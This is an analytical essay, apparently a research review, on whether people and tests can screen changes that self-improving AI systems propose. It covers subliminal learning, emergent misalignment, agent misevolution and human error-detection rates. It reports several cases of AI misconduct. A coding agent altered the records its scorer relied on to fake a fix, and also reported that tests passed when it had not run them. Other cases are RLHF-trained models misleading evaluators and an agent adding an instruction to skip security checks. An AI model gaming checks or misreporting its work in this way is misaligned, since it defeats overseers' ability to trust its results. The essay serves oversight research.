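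The signal is in the 10,000 lists, though a reader could study all of them and find only numbers. When Nief and colleagues varied the random choices in the experiment, those made while generating the data mattered much more than those made during training. Two batches from the same teacher can therefore look equally unremarkable but have quite different effects.

Later work has partly located the signal. As Nief and colleagues recount, Schrodi and colleagues traced it to places where the teacher would choose a different next digit from the one the student would choose. When they excluded those places from training, the effect disappeared. Zur and colleagues suggested that a digit could matter because, inside the network, making one word more likely can unavoidably make unrelated words more likely too. Someone with access to both models could compute where they differ, but a reviewer who has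 only the lists and does not know what instruction the teacher received cannot.

A short calculation offers a more general explanation. Suppose that the student has weights *θ* and the teacher has slightly different weights, *θ* + *Δ*. For any set of inputs, let *J* be the grid of numbers that records how much each output moves when each weight moves a little. The outputs of the two models then differ by about *JΔ*. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJᵀJΔ*, where *η* sets the size of the step. Multiplying this step by *Δ* shows whether it points toward the teacher:

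*Δᵀ*(*ηJᵀJΔ*) = *η*‖*JΔ*‖² ≥ 0.

The result is a squared length times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher therefore moves the student toward the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the inputs are about.

The calculation is approximate, and a student could move toward its teacher overall without acquiring a particular trait. It also assumes that the teacher's weights differ from the student's. In the wolf experiment, the teacher was given an instruction instead, so the calculation applies only to the extent that the instruction acts like a small change in weights.

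Whether the student and teacher share starting weights matters most for self-improvement. If the student began as an unrelated network, *Δ* would not be small, the approximation would fail, and there would be no reason to expect the teacher's preferences to transfer. Developers could therefore reduce the risk by taking training data from an unrelated model. The risk is higher when a model writes data for a retrained copy of itself, and may be lower when it writes data for a successor trained from scratch.

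Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of *LoRA*, a cheap way to adjust a trained network. LoRA leaves the original grid of weights *W*₀ alone and learns a correction to it,

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*,

where *B* and *A* are thin grids of numbers, *r* (the rank) is their width, and *α* controls the size of the correction. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 numbers to learn instead of 16 million. In the wolf experiment, wolves appeared in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, in 50.4 per cent at rank 32, and in 10.3 per cent at rank 512. In the animal experiments generally, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

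The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before each question. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9 per cent of its answers mentioned wolves, but with Qwen's default prompt only 0.9 per cent did. A reviewer would therefore need to know the rank and both prompts to forecast the effect of the lists, and none of these appears in the data.

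It is unclear how widely the LoRA explanation applies. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how it adjusts those models for customers. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) report in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* that OpenAI no longer offers that service for the GPT-4 models in the original study, which makes it hard for other researchers to check. Their study used open models instead, and added preferences for actors and politicians and a task in which the teacher generates chess moves. Their results support the original claims, but the effect varied in strength between traits and tasks, and one model showed almost none.

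*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for animals transferred in all eight of its new training tasks. This is consistent with Nief and colleagues, because an effect can appear in many tasks and still depend on the training method. A company that adjusts every weight in its model may face less risk from such data than the early reports suggested. But the original experiments covered misalignment as well as animal preferences, and used computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers, so the possible harm is not limited to a preference for an animal.

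Hidden transfer may occur even if people write all the examples. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which traits pass through the selection of data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models already score and filter web pages for training. If a model chose 50,000 examples from a collection of millions, a reviewer who read only the chosen examples could not see what the model had passed over.

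### Visible faults with wider effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a different problem, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They trained language models on a narrow set of insecure code examples, and the models became misaligned on subjects unrelated to code.

A reviewer with some knowledge of security could have found the faults in these examples. She would have predicted that the model would write insecure programs, but had little reason to predict misconduct on other subjects. If she rejected the data because of the bad code, she would have prevented the wider harm without knowing about it. The danger is that she might accept a few faulty examples, reasonably assuming that any damage would be confined to code and that a later check would catch it.

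In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in the model and its training. The misalignment was broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. Before the narrow training, they recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers inside a network as it processes an input, on the test questions. From these they could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

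They also measured how training had changed the activations. The changes for the training examples and for the test questions overlapped moderately or highly, which suggests that learning to write bad code shifts the activations in much the same direction when the model answers other questions. They tried different training schedules to avoid this, but none of the strong runs fitted the narrow examples equally well while keeping the model better aligned elsewhere.

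This work is encouraging for developers, who can record activations before they adopt a change, but less so for a reviewer who has only the data, because the useful information came from the model. Fitting such a forecast also requires knowing how earlier models turned out.

Even data with no visible faults can make a model less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies AI systems that improve themselves and uses the word *misevolution* for cases in which this goes wrong. One of the systems, Absolute Zero, alternates between setting itself coding exercises and solving them. Shao and colleagues ran this process for 200 steps and gave the model a standard set of harmful requests after every ten. The share of safe responses fell steadily, and they report such a decline even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly unsafe.

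Some of the starting models were base models, which have not yet had the training that usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so their decline in safety is weak evidence that self-training destroys deliberate safeguards. But safety also fell in a Llama model that had already had such training. Extra safety training afterwards helped only a little. For example, it raised the share of safe responses in one Absolute Zero model from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

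A reader of the coding exercises would have seen only coding exercises, but she might have predicted the direction of the change if she knew the research on ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Researchers had reported by 2024 that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). But she could not have worked out the size of the decline from the exercises.

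### Memory, tools and workflows

An AI agent can also improve without any change to its weights. It may keep notes on past tasks, write tools for later use, or rearrange the steps it follows. A reviewer can read all of this because it is ordinary text and code.

Notes can alter an agent's behaviour considerably, even when the underlying model stays the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of real software problems three times and write notes summarising the strategies that had helped. They then asked it for malicious programs. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of these requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

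In another experiment, a customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds of simulated conversation. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had come to associate refunds with good ratings. A reviewer could have read an accurate record of that conversation, but to foresee the collapse she would have had to guess the general lesson the agent would draw from it.

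A further experiment used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and ratings. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and the agent told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose the action with the best record over the interests of the people involved, but they never did so without the histories. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories, so the figure measures how susceptible the models are to them, not how often such histories arise in real use.

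*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated this experiment on 11 newer models. In the customer-service cases, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0 to 100 per cent once it had the histories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields, with or without the histories. Because the two models responded differently, reading the histories is not enough to predict their effect.

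The replication was not fully independent. Several of Shao's colleagues work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which also helped write an earlier edition of the newer report, and both studies used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge safety. The results also differ in that ten of the 11 models in the newer study gave unsafe responses in 40 to 80 per cent of the sales cases without any history, so memory cannot explain all of the unsafe behaviour there.

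Tools are easier to check. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might write a small program as a tool, such as unpacking an archive of files. They then gave the agents a similar but riskier task, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. The tool itself was vulnerable in 24 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the model. These vulnerabilities were of known types, which a security engineer could recognise in the code.

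In the remaining unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. One agent had written a tool to find personal details, such as names and telephone numbers, in customer records. The agent later applied it to medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. The tool had no flaw when used on customer records, so a reviewer would have needed to anticipate its use on medical records.

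Agents also adopt code that other people have written. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28 per cent of the time, but 69 per cent when told to assess each project's safety first. Results varied more in the 2026 study, where a safety reminder reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate of adopting such code from 95 to under 3 per cent, while the open model Seed-OSS stayed at 89 per cent. The malicious lines were in the text, so these failures came from careless reading and not from a limit on what reading can reveal.

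Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that left an equally visible trace. One agent rewrote another's instructions and could also revise its own method of rewriting them. Some of the practice tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for, and checking them got in the way, so the first agent added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks. A reviewer who read the instruction when it first appeared could have rejected it, provided she knew what the check was for.

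Changes to a workflow can be harder to judge. Shao and colleagues let a search program rearrange the steps of a coding agent for 20 rounds and kept the version that performed best on programming tasks. Instead of writing one answer, as the original agent did, this version wrote three independently and then settled on a final answer. It refused 5.6 per cent of malicious requests, down from 36.3 per cent for the original, and carried out 83.1 per cent, up from 54.4 per cent.

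The new workflow looks harmless, but someone who asked how it would handle a refusal could have made a fair prediction. Suppose that the last step prefers any program to a refusal. The agent then refuses only if all three attempts do. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3 per cent of the time, the chance of this is

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%,

which is close to the measured 5.6 per cent. The close match may be partly luck, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time. But Shao and colleagues did find that the last step favoured more detailed answers. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed text to simulate this.

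### Which effects a reader can foresee

These experiments suggest a rough ranking of changes by how easily a reviewer can tell their effects from the proposal, starting with the easiest. The order is a matter of judgement, since nobody has directly compared the different kinds of change.

| Change | What a reader can establish | What else decides the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tile size in a matrix routine | The products stay the same, apart from rounding | The chip and the matrices, which determine the speed |
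| Standing instruction | What behaviour it asks for | How the model interprets and obeys it |
| New tool | Whether its code has known faults | What the agent later uses it for |
| New workflow | Which steps follow which | How the model handles each step on unfamiliar requests |
| Note in memory | Whether it is accurate | What general lesson the model draws from it |
| Training examples | Whether each one is true and harmless | The starting weights, the training method and the other examples |

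The grading rule also belongs near the bottom, because its effect depends on answers that the network has not yet produced.

The ranking could change. A defender of screening could reply that reviewers can check for effects like these once they know about them. A reviewer who has read about misevolution will ask how a new workflow affects refusals, and one who has read about subliminal learning will ask which model generated the numbers. Even the hidden effects seem to follow some patterns. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* compares 30 traits and finds consistent clusters of related ones, although the strength of individual effects varies considerably. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that can identify and prevent hidden transfer without harming task performance.

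This reply is at least partly right. The workflow calculation requires only the old system's refusal rate and a guess about the last step. Developers could also adopt rules that work without anyone decoding the data, such as refusing number lists from a model that shares the student's starting weights.

But much of this knowledge came from training models and examining the results, and a reviewer cannot get it by reading more carefully. Warning a model about a known effect does not always remove it. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references, not rules, which reduced unsafe responses in the refund-like cases from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent on average. In the 2026 study, a similar safety instruction eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but left them at 100 per cent in customer service. Developers who rely on what happened to earlier models would have to confirm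 it for each new one, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded in opposite ways to the same histories.

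## How many faults human reviewers catch

Some unsafe changes leave a sign that a reviewer could find, such as the standing instruction to skip a security check. Researchers can measure how often people notice such signs by giving them work with known faults and counting how many they report.

### Known faults in human work

In a study published in 2013, security researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application by hand for security flaws. The application had seven known flaws, all of common types, such as one that lets an attacker type a database command into a box meant for something like a name. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that they differed partly in how readily they called something a flaw.

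Reviewers catch more faults when they know what to look for. In another experiment, developers reviewed code that did not properly check its input. Many who missed the flaw at first found it after the researchers warned them about it, but 60 participants still did not. A company could similarly warn its reviewers about kinds of unsafe change it has already seen, but not about new kinds.

Referees for academic journals do something closer to judging a training method, because they usually read an account of the research without repeating it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 referees of the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, then sent all three to every referee. The referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29 per cent),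 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some referees had received face-to-face training or a self-study package, but neither made much difference.

Referees in the *BMJ*'s training trial did not rush their reviews. They spent an average of just under two hours on each paper, with or without training, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found ten studies of referee training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

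The error referees noticed most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of the referees who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that referees are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. The 50,000 training examples pose a similar difficulty, because they matter mostly for how they fit with everything else.

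A referee needs only one serious error to reject a paper, so the share of referees who find none matters more than the average of about three out of nine. If every referee had the same 29 per cent chance of seeing each error, only about one in 20 would find none, and the standard deviation of the number found would be about 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so some referees were much more observant than others, and probably more than one in 20 found nothing. A proposed change may also have only one fault, and then the relevant figure is the 29 per cent chance of seeing it.

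These results may not carry over directly to AI proposals. A reviewer at an AI company, like a referee, often has to judge a method from a description. But she can also train a copy of the network and test it, whereas a referee usually can't rerun a medical trial, so she should catch more of the faults that a trial run would reveal. However, all the work in these experiments contained faults, and a reviewer who has approved the last 99 changes may read the next one less carefully. The experiments also included only faults that researchers knew how to plant. Before researchers described emergent misalignment in 2025, nobody would have thought to test whether reviewers could predict it from a batch of insecure code.

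### Work that training has fitted to its judges

Nobody had adapted the errors in the *BMJ* papers to the referees' habits. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI trained on approval may adapt its errors to its reviewers' habits without intending to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. RLHF, or *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, is a standard way to train a language model on people's judgements. Usually a second model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

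Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the model argued for the one it chose. The reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. They could run the program and write their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

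The evaluators saw work from before and after the reward training without knowing which was which. They accepted these shares of the wrong answers and programs:

| Task and source of the reward | Time allowed | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward learned from verdicts on similar answers | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
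| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' overall approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, although the work was hardly any more likely to be correct.

The programming task shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests supplied with each problem. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, but afterward they could pass every test the evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled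 logic, so evaluators had to rely even more on their tests.

Carelessness does not explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on programs produced after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead of human approval, it made fewer mistakes, and its mistakes misled people far less often. Developers could do the same for a matrix routine, but not for a grading rule, because they have no correct answers to check it against. If they train a model to propose grading rules, they will probably have to reward it for proposals that people like, and in their study Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training made wrong work more convincing.

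The figures for the questions probably overstate the problem. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (more than 3,500 words), and most people can read only about a fifth of that in the three minutes allowed. Even before training, the evaluators were wrong 41 to 43 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The programming figures are more informative because the students had time to run the code, but only ten students took part, and they were judging puzzles. Both models were also very small by current standards, with about 7 billion weights each. The time limits were fixed, so the experiment could not test Christiano's expectation that deception becomes harder as evaluation gets longer.

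In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on surface cues, including length, formality and the number of citations. This suggests that evaluators use such cues when they cannot check everything. A grading rule that gives points for citations would train a model to add them, and reviewers might then approve more of its answers whether or not the sources existed.

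### Reviewers with AI help

Leike proposes an assistant that points out faults people miss. Early results were encouraging. William Saunders and colleagues ran the test on text summaries that Leike described, in 2022. In 2024, OpenAI reported that CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, helped catch bugs in programs written by other models. That year, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that judges reached more truthful answers when the models debating were more persuasive.

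Wen and colleagues noted that Saunders and colleagues had tested their method on subtle, misleading errors, but that most other studies of AI assistance had not. A critic that finds ordinary bugs may do worse on the bugs that earlier reviewers overlooked.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) examines how to help a person judge the output of an AI that is right most of the time. It reports two studies of human judges, one of which let them question an AI system freely, and concludes that it is difficult to give them meaningful help. This is partly because a judge who simply agrees with such a system will usually be right, so to do better she has to recognise the few cases in which it is wrong.

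*EduPanel* (2026) describes a group of three AI agents that rate teaching videos, and reports how often experts caught errors in the ratings. Researchers planted the errors and asked the experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts objected to 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often: 29 per cent of those wrong by two points, 41 per cent of those wrong by three, and 55 per cent of those wrong by four.

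With rates like these, a person can make a good system worse. Suppose that an AI's verdicts are right 90 per cent of the time, and that overruling a verdict always reverses it. Experts who overrule 44 per cent of the wrong verdicts and 10 per cent of the right ones will end up with

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.44 ≈ 85%

of verdicts correct, which is lower than if they had stayed out of it. They improve the total only if the AI is wrong more than about 18.5 per cent of the time. This counts every mistake equally, though. Screening could still be worthwhile for a company that would much rather lose ten good changes than adopt one unsafe change.

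The experts in *EduPanel* had also rated the videos themselves, and could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 17 per cent of their ratings when the AI was correct and 21 per cent when its rating contained a planted error, so they do not seem to have learned much more from the AI when it was right than when it was wrong.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. An engineer who has to sign off on each change might therefore do better than a paid volunteer. Bodkin and colleagues also see progress in scalable oversight in limited settings, but say there is no documented case of a leading AI company using its methods in production.

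### What experts catch and how they become experts

Most of the people in these experiments had only minutes or hours, and few knew the subject as well as the work's author might have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test under conditions much closer to ideal. The team gave AI agents the central questions of two AI research papers that were not yet public, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as if for a major conference.

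The first question was about the personas language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The second was how to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a model trained on such tables to be reliable. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no usable signal existed after trying a few without success. David Africa called the persona paper's prose "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of hiding what the agent had done. Both agents had relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. A later run on the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

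This is some of the best evidence that people can reject poor research by an AI. The agents knew that reviewers would use the conference's criteria and had days to revise, but they produced nothing that could pass. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the papers more convincing. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative.

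But the experiment doesn't give a detection rate, because neither paper looked good while being wrong. The graders had also spent months on the same question, an advantage most reviewers lack. A company whose staff have already done that work has less need for an AI's answer. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although Kirgis and colleagues had no doubt that the papers were poor.

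Ordinary expert review is much less consistent. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, where the original authors had submitted their papers, had two committees review the same set of that year's submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They were judging merit, which may be harder to agree on than whether a change is unsafe. Still, a developer who relies on one panel's approval of a research conclusion should not assume that another panel would have approved it.

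The agents also received reviews from AI systems. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults the human experts later considered most serious, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that too much weight. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter reviewer could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper. A person relying on such reviews would need some of the expertise the tools were supposed to provide in order to judge which tool to believe and which of its complaints were fatal.

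Engineers normally acquire that expertise by doing the work, and they may acquire less of it if an AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library with or without an AI assistant. The library was for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other tasks while it waits for one to finish. Shen and Tamkin then tested 52 engineers on their understanding of the library.

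Anthropic reports that participants who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, while those who had written the code by hand averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Participants took the quiz after using an unfamiliar library for the first time, so their results are weak evidence about engineers who already know the code they are reviewing. The quiz also didn't test whether they could find faults in a proposed change. But a self-improving AI would often propose methods that are new to its reviewers, who may well learn about them with an AI's help. Two other recent papers have similar findings. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.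 *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) finds that when people use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, how well they perform on existing code does not track how well they comprehend it.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI code that contained deliberate bugs. About 64 per cent agreed that they understood code better when they had written it themselves, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed.

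Reviewers can be confident in a check that wasn't good enough. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected scientists' accounts of using AI to write research code. Just over half said they checked the code by running it, and other common methods were looking at the output and reading the code. Less experienced programmers rated the tool's ability above their own, while more experienced ones rated themselves higher. If the same holds for reviewers, those least able to find faults are also the most likely to believe the AI's work has none.

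### How close these rates come to what screening needs

To have a 95 per cent chance of accepting none of the 10 unsafe changes among 1,000 proposals, reviewers can miss only about one unsafe change in 200. The lowest miss rate measured above is nearly 30 per cent, for students judging programs not yet optimised through training to pass their review. At that rate, reviewers would accept about three of the 10 on average and have about a 97 per cent chance of accepting at least one.

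Hiring more reviewers would help less than it might appear, because some errors are noticed much less often than others, as they were by the *BMJ* referees. If every referee had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing any given error, 15 referees together would miss only about one error in 200. If each referee instead had a 50 per cent chance of noticing any error in one half and a 10 per cent chance of noticing any error in the other, the average would still be 30 per cent, but 15 referees would miss about one error in ten, nearly all of them from the harder half. Reducing the misses to one in 200 would then take 44 referees.

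Reviewers could also become stricter, but they would then reject more correct work. In the rough model with two bell curves, the *EduPanel* figures of 44 per cent of errors caught and 10 per cent false alarms put the curves only about 1.1 standard deviations apart. To miss no more than one error in 200, the same experts would have to reject about 93 per cent of the correct ratings. A company that applied this policy to its AI's proposals would lose almost all the benefit it had hoped to gain from them.

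None of these rates comes from engineers screening changes to an AI system. Those engineers might do much better, because they can run experiments and spend days on an important change. The closest thing to such a review was the grading by Kirgis and colleagues' experts, which went well, but nobody had hidden a fault for them to find.

Reviewers in practice may also have less time than participants in experiments. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people on court cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. Participants had ten minutes per case, while court staff usually spend about four. When time ran out, any legal requirement a participant had not checked counted as satisfied. An acceptance gate with the same rule would adopt any proposed change its reviewers had not reached, so a company short of time would do better to reject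 such changes by default.

A company could measure how often its reviewers miss unsafe changes by planting known ones in the review queue. It would need to plant about 600, and the reviewers would have to catch all of them, before it could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in 200 changes of the kind it planted. This would be expensive, but it would give reviewers a reason to keep reading closely, because they would know that one of the next few changes might be a plant.

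## Whether tests on the changed model can catch what reviewers miss

Developers who test a changed copy of the model before deciding can discover some effects that no reader of the proposal could find. In the subliminal learning experiments, asking the trained model about its favourite animal immediately revealed a liking for wolves that nobody could have found in the lists of numbers, but someone had to think of asking about animals.

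### A trial before adoption

A careful trial has four steps:

1. Build a trial version of the model with the change, and run it in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment where it can do no damage.
2. Give the trial version and the current version the same tests, including *held-out* tests, which the proposer has never seen.
3. Check that the improvement also appears on the held-out tests, and that no other important score has fallen by more than chance would explain.
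4. Adopt the trial version or discard it, and keep the old version in case the developers need to restore it.

A proposer that knows the tests can raise its score without improving anything else. Held-out tests, which the proposer has not seen, make this harder. It also helps to compare the changed model with the old version, because a score means little by itself. Developers might tolerate a model that invents 3 per cent of its citations if they didn't know that the old one invented 1 per cent.

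*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes. A program first checks that an edit touches at most 12 files, all of which the agent is allowed to change. It then scores the edited agent on familiar and held-out tasks. It rejects the edit if either score falls by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if the agent now costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the program holds the edit for a person to review, which is sensible because a gain that large may mean the test is faulty.

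The gate has had little use so far. The agent has tried only once to adopt advice it wrote for itself, and the gate rejected the advice on cost. Elsewhere in the system, agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. In another run, an agent wrote a scoring program that rewarded the wrong direction, and none of the system's checks caught it. One researcher reported all of this about his own system, but he had little reason to invent the failures.

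### An agent that rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine adopts a rewrite of itself only if it can prove that the rewrite is better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with a simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the agent could change only the code around them. Each round worked as follows:

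1. A program picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature, and wrote the feature into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and attempted more tasks, up to 200 for the most promising agents.

The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

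The gains carried over to a different benchmark and a different language model. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's share. When the researchers replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

The archive kept every agent that could still edit code, and a low test score only made an agent less likely to be used to produce new ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a rule requiring improvement at every step would have discarded them. A developer could keep such versions in the sandbox for further trials without deploying them.

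Zhang and colleagues also had the system work on a known fault. During long tasks, the language model sometimes wrote out the text of a command and its result without running anything. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run them. New agents could score up to 2 points for preventing this. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by making real improvements. Another got the full 2 points after only two changes to its code, but it had not fixed the fault. Contrary to its instructions, it had altered the records that the scoring program relied on.

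A gate based on the score would have chosen the fake repair over the real one. Comparing the agent's code before and after the change shows what the agent had done, and the change is only a few dozen lines long. In this case, someone who read the code and knew how the scoring worked could have caught what the test missed. Hiding the scoring program from the agents didn't prevent this gaming, though the researchers found it was more frequent when the agents could see the program.

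Developers can better protect a test by putting everything it depends on out of the proposer's reach. Ganesan's system does this by separating the files that the agent may edit from those that determine its score. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces improvements. The evaluation stayed fixed, and the agents improved on held-out tasks in reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots.

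An evaluation that stays fixed can still be flawed. Contaminated practice tasks produced the inherited instruction to skip security checks in this successor system. Pu and colleagues also cite a study by Song and colleagues in which the scores used to accept changes rose while externally measured correctness fell.

### Training methods judged on unseen tests

New training examples and grading rules alter a model's weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine never changed. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on AI agents that propose such changes. The researchers chose ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with whatever the user believes, and small open models that showed them. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly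 proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score.

Three to five tests measured each fault. For each test, a program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. Suppose that a method achieves 60 per cent of the possible improvement on two tests and nothing on a third. The ordinary average is 40 per cent, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not get a good score by doing well on one test and neglecting another.

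The agents never saw the questions in these tests and did not know about a further held-out test. On that test, the top method for each of the ten faults did better than the original model. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Finally, an AI auditor called Petri talked with each model in situations it invented to try to bring out the fault. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.

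This is the strongest evidence so far that developers can screen changes to training by their results. Nobody had to predict how a training method would change the network. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, because methods the agents tuned on only one test did not generalise.

Even a good held-out test becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between changes. If 150 methods are equally good and chance shifts each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 8 points (2.6 standard deviations) above the true value by luck alone. Chen and colleagues used the held-out test to choose among the leading methods, so they kept Petri as a check that had played no part in the choice. A company that ran 1,000 proposals through one held-out test would increasingly select changes that happened to suit that test, even if no proposer ever saw the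 questions.

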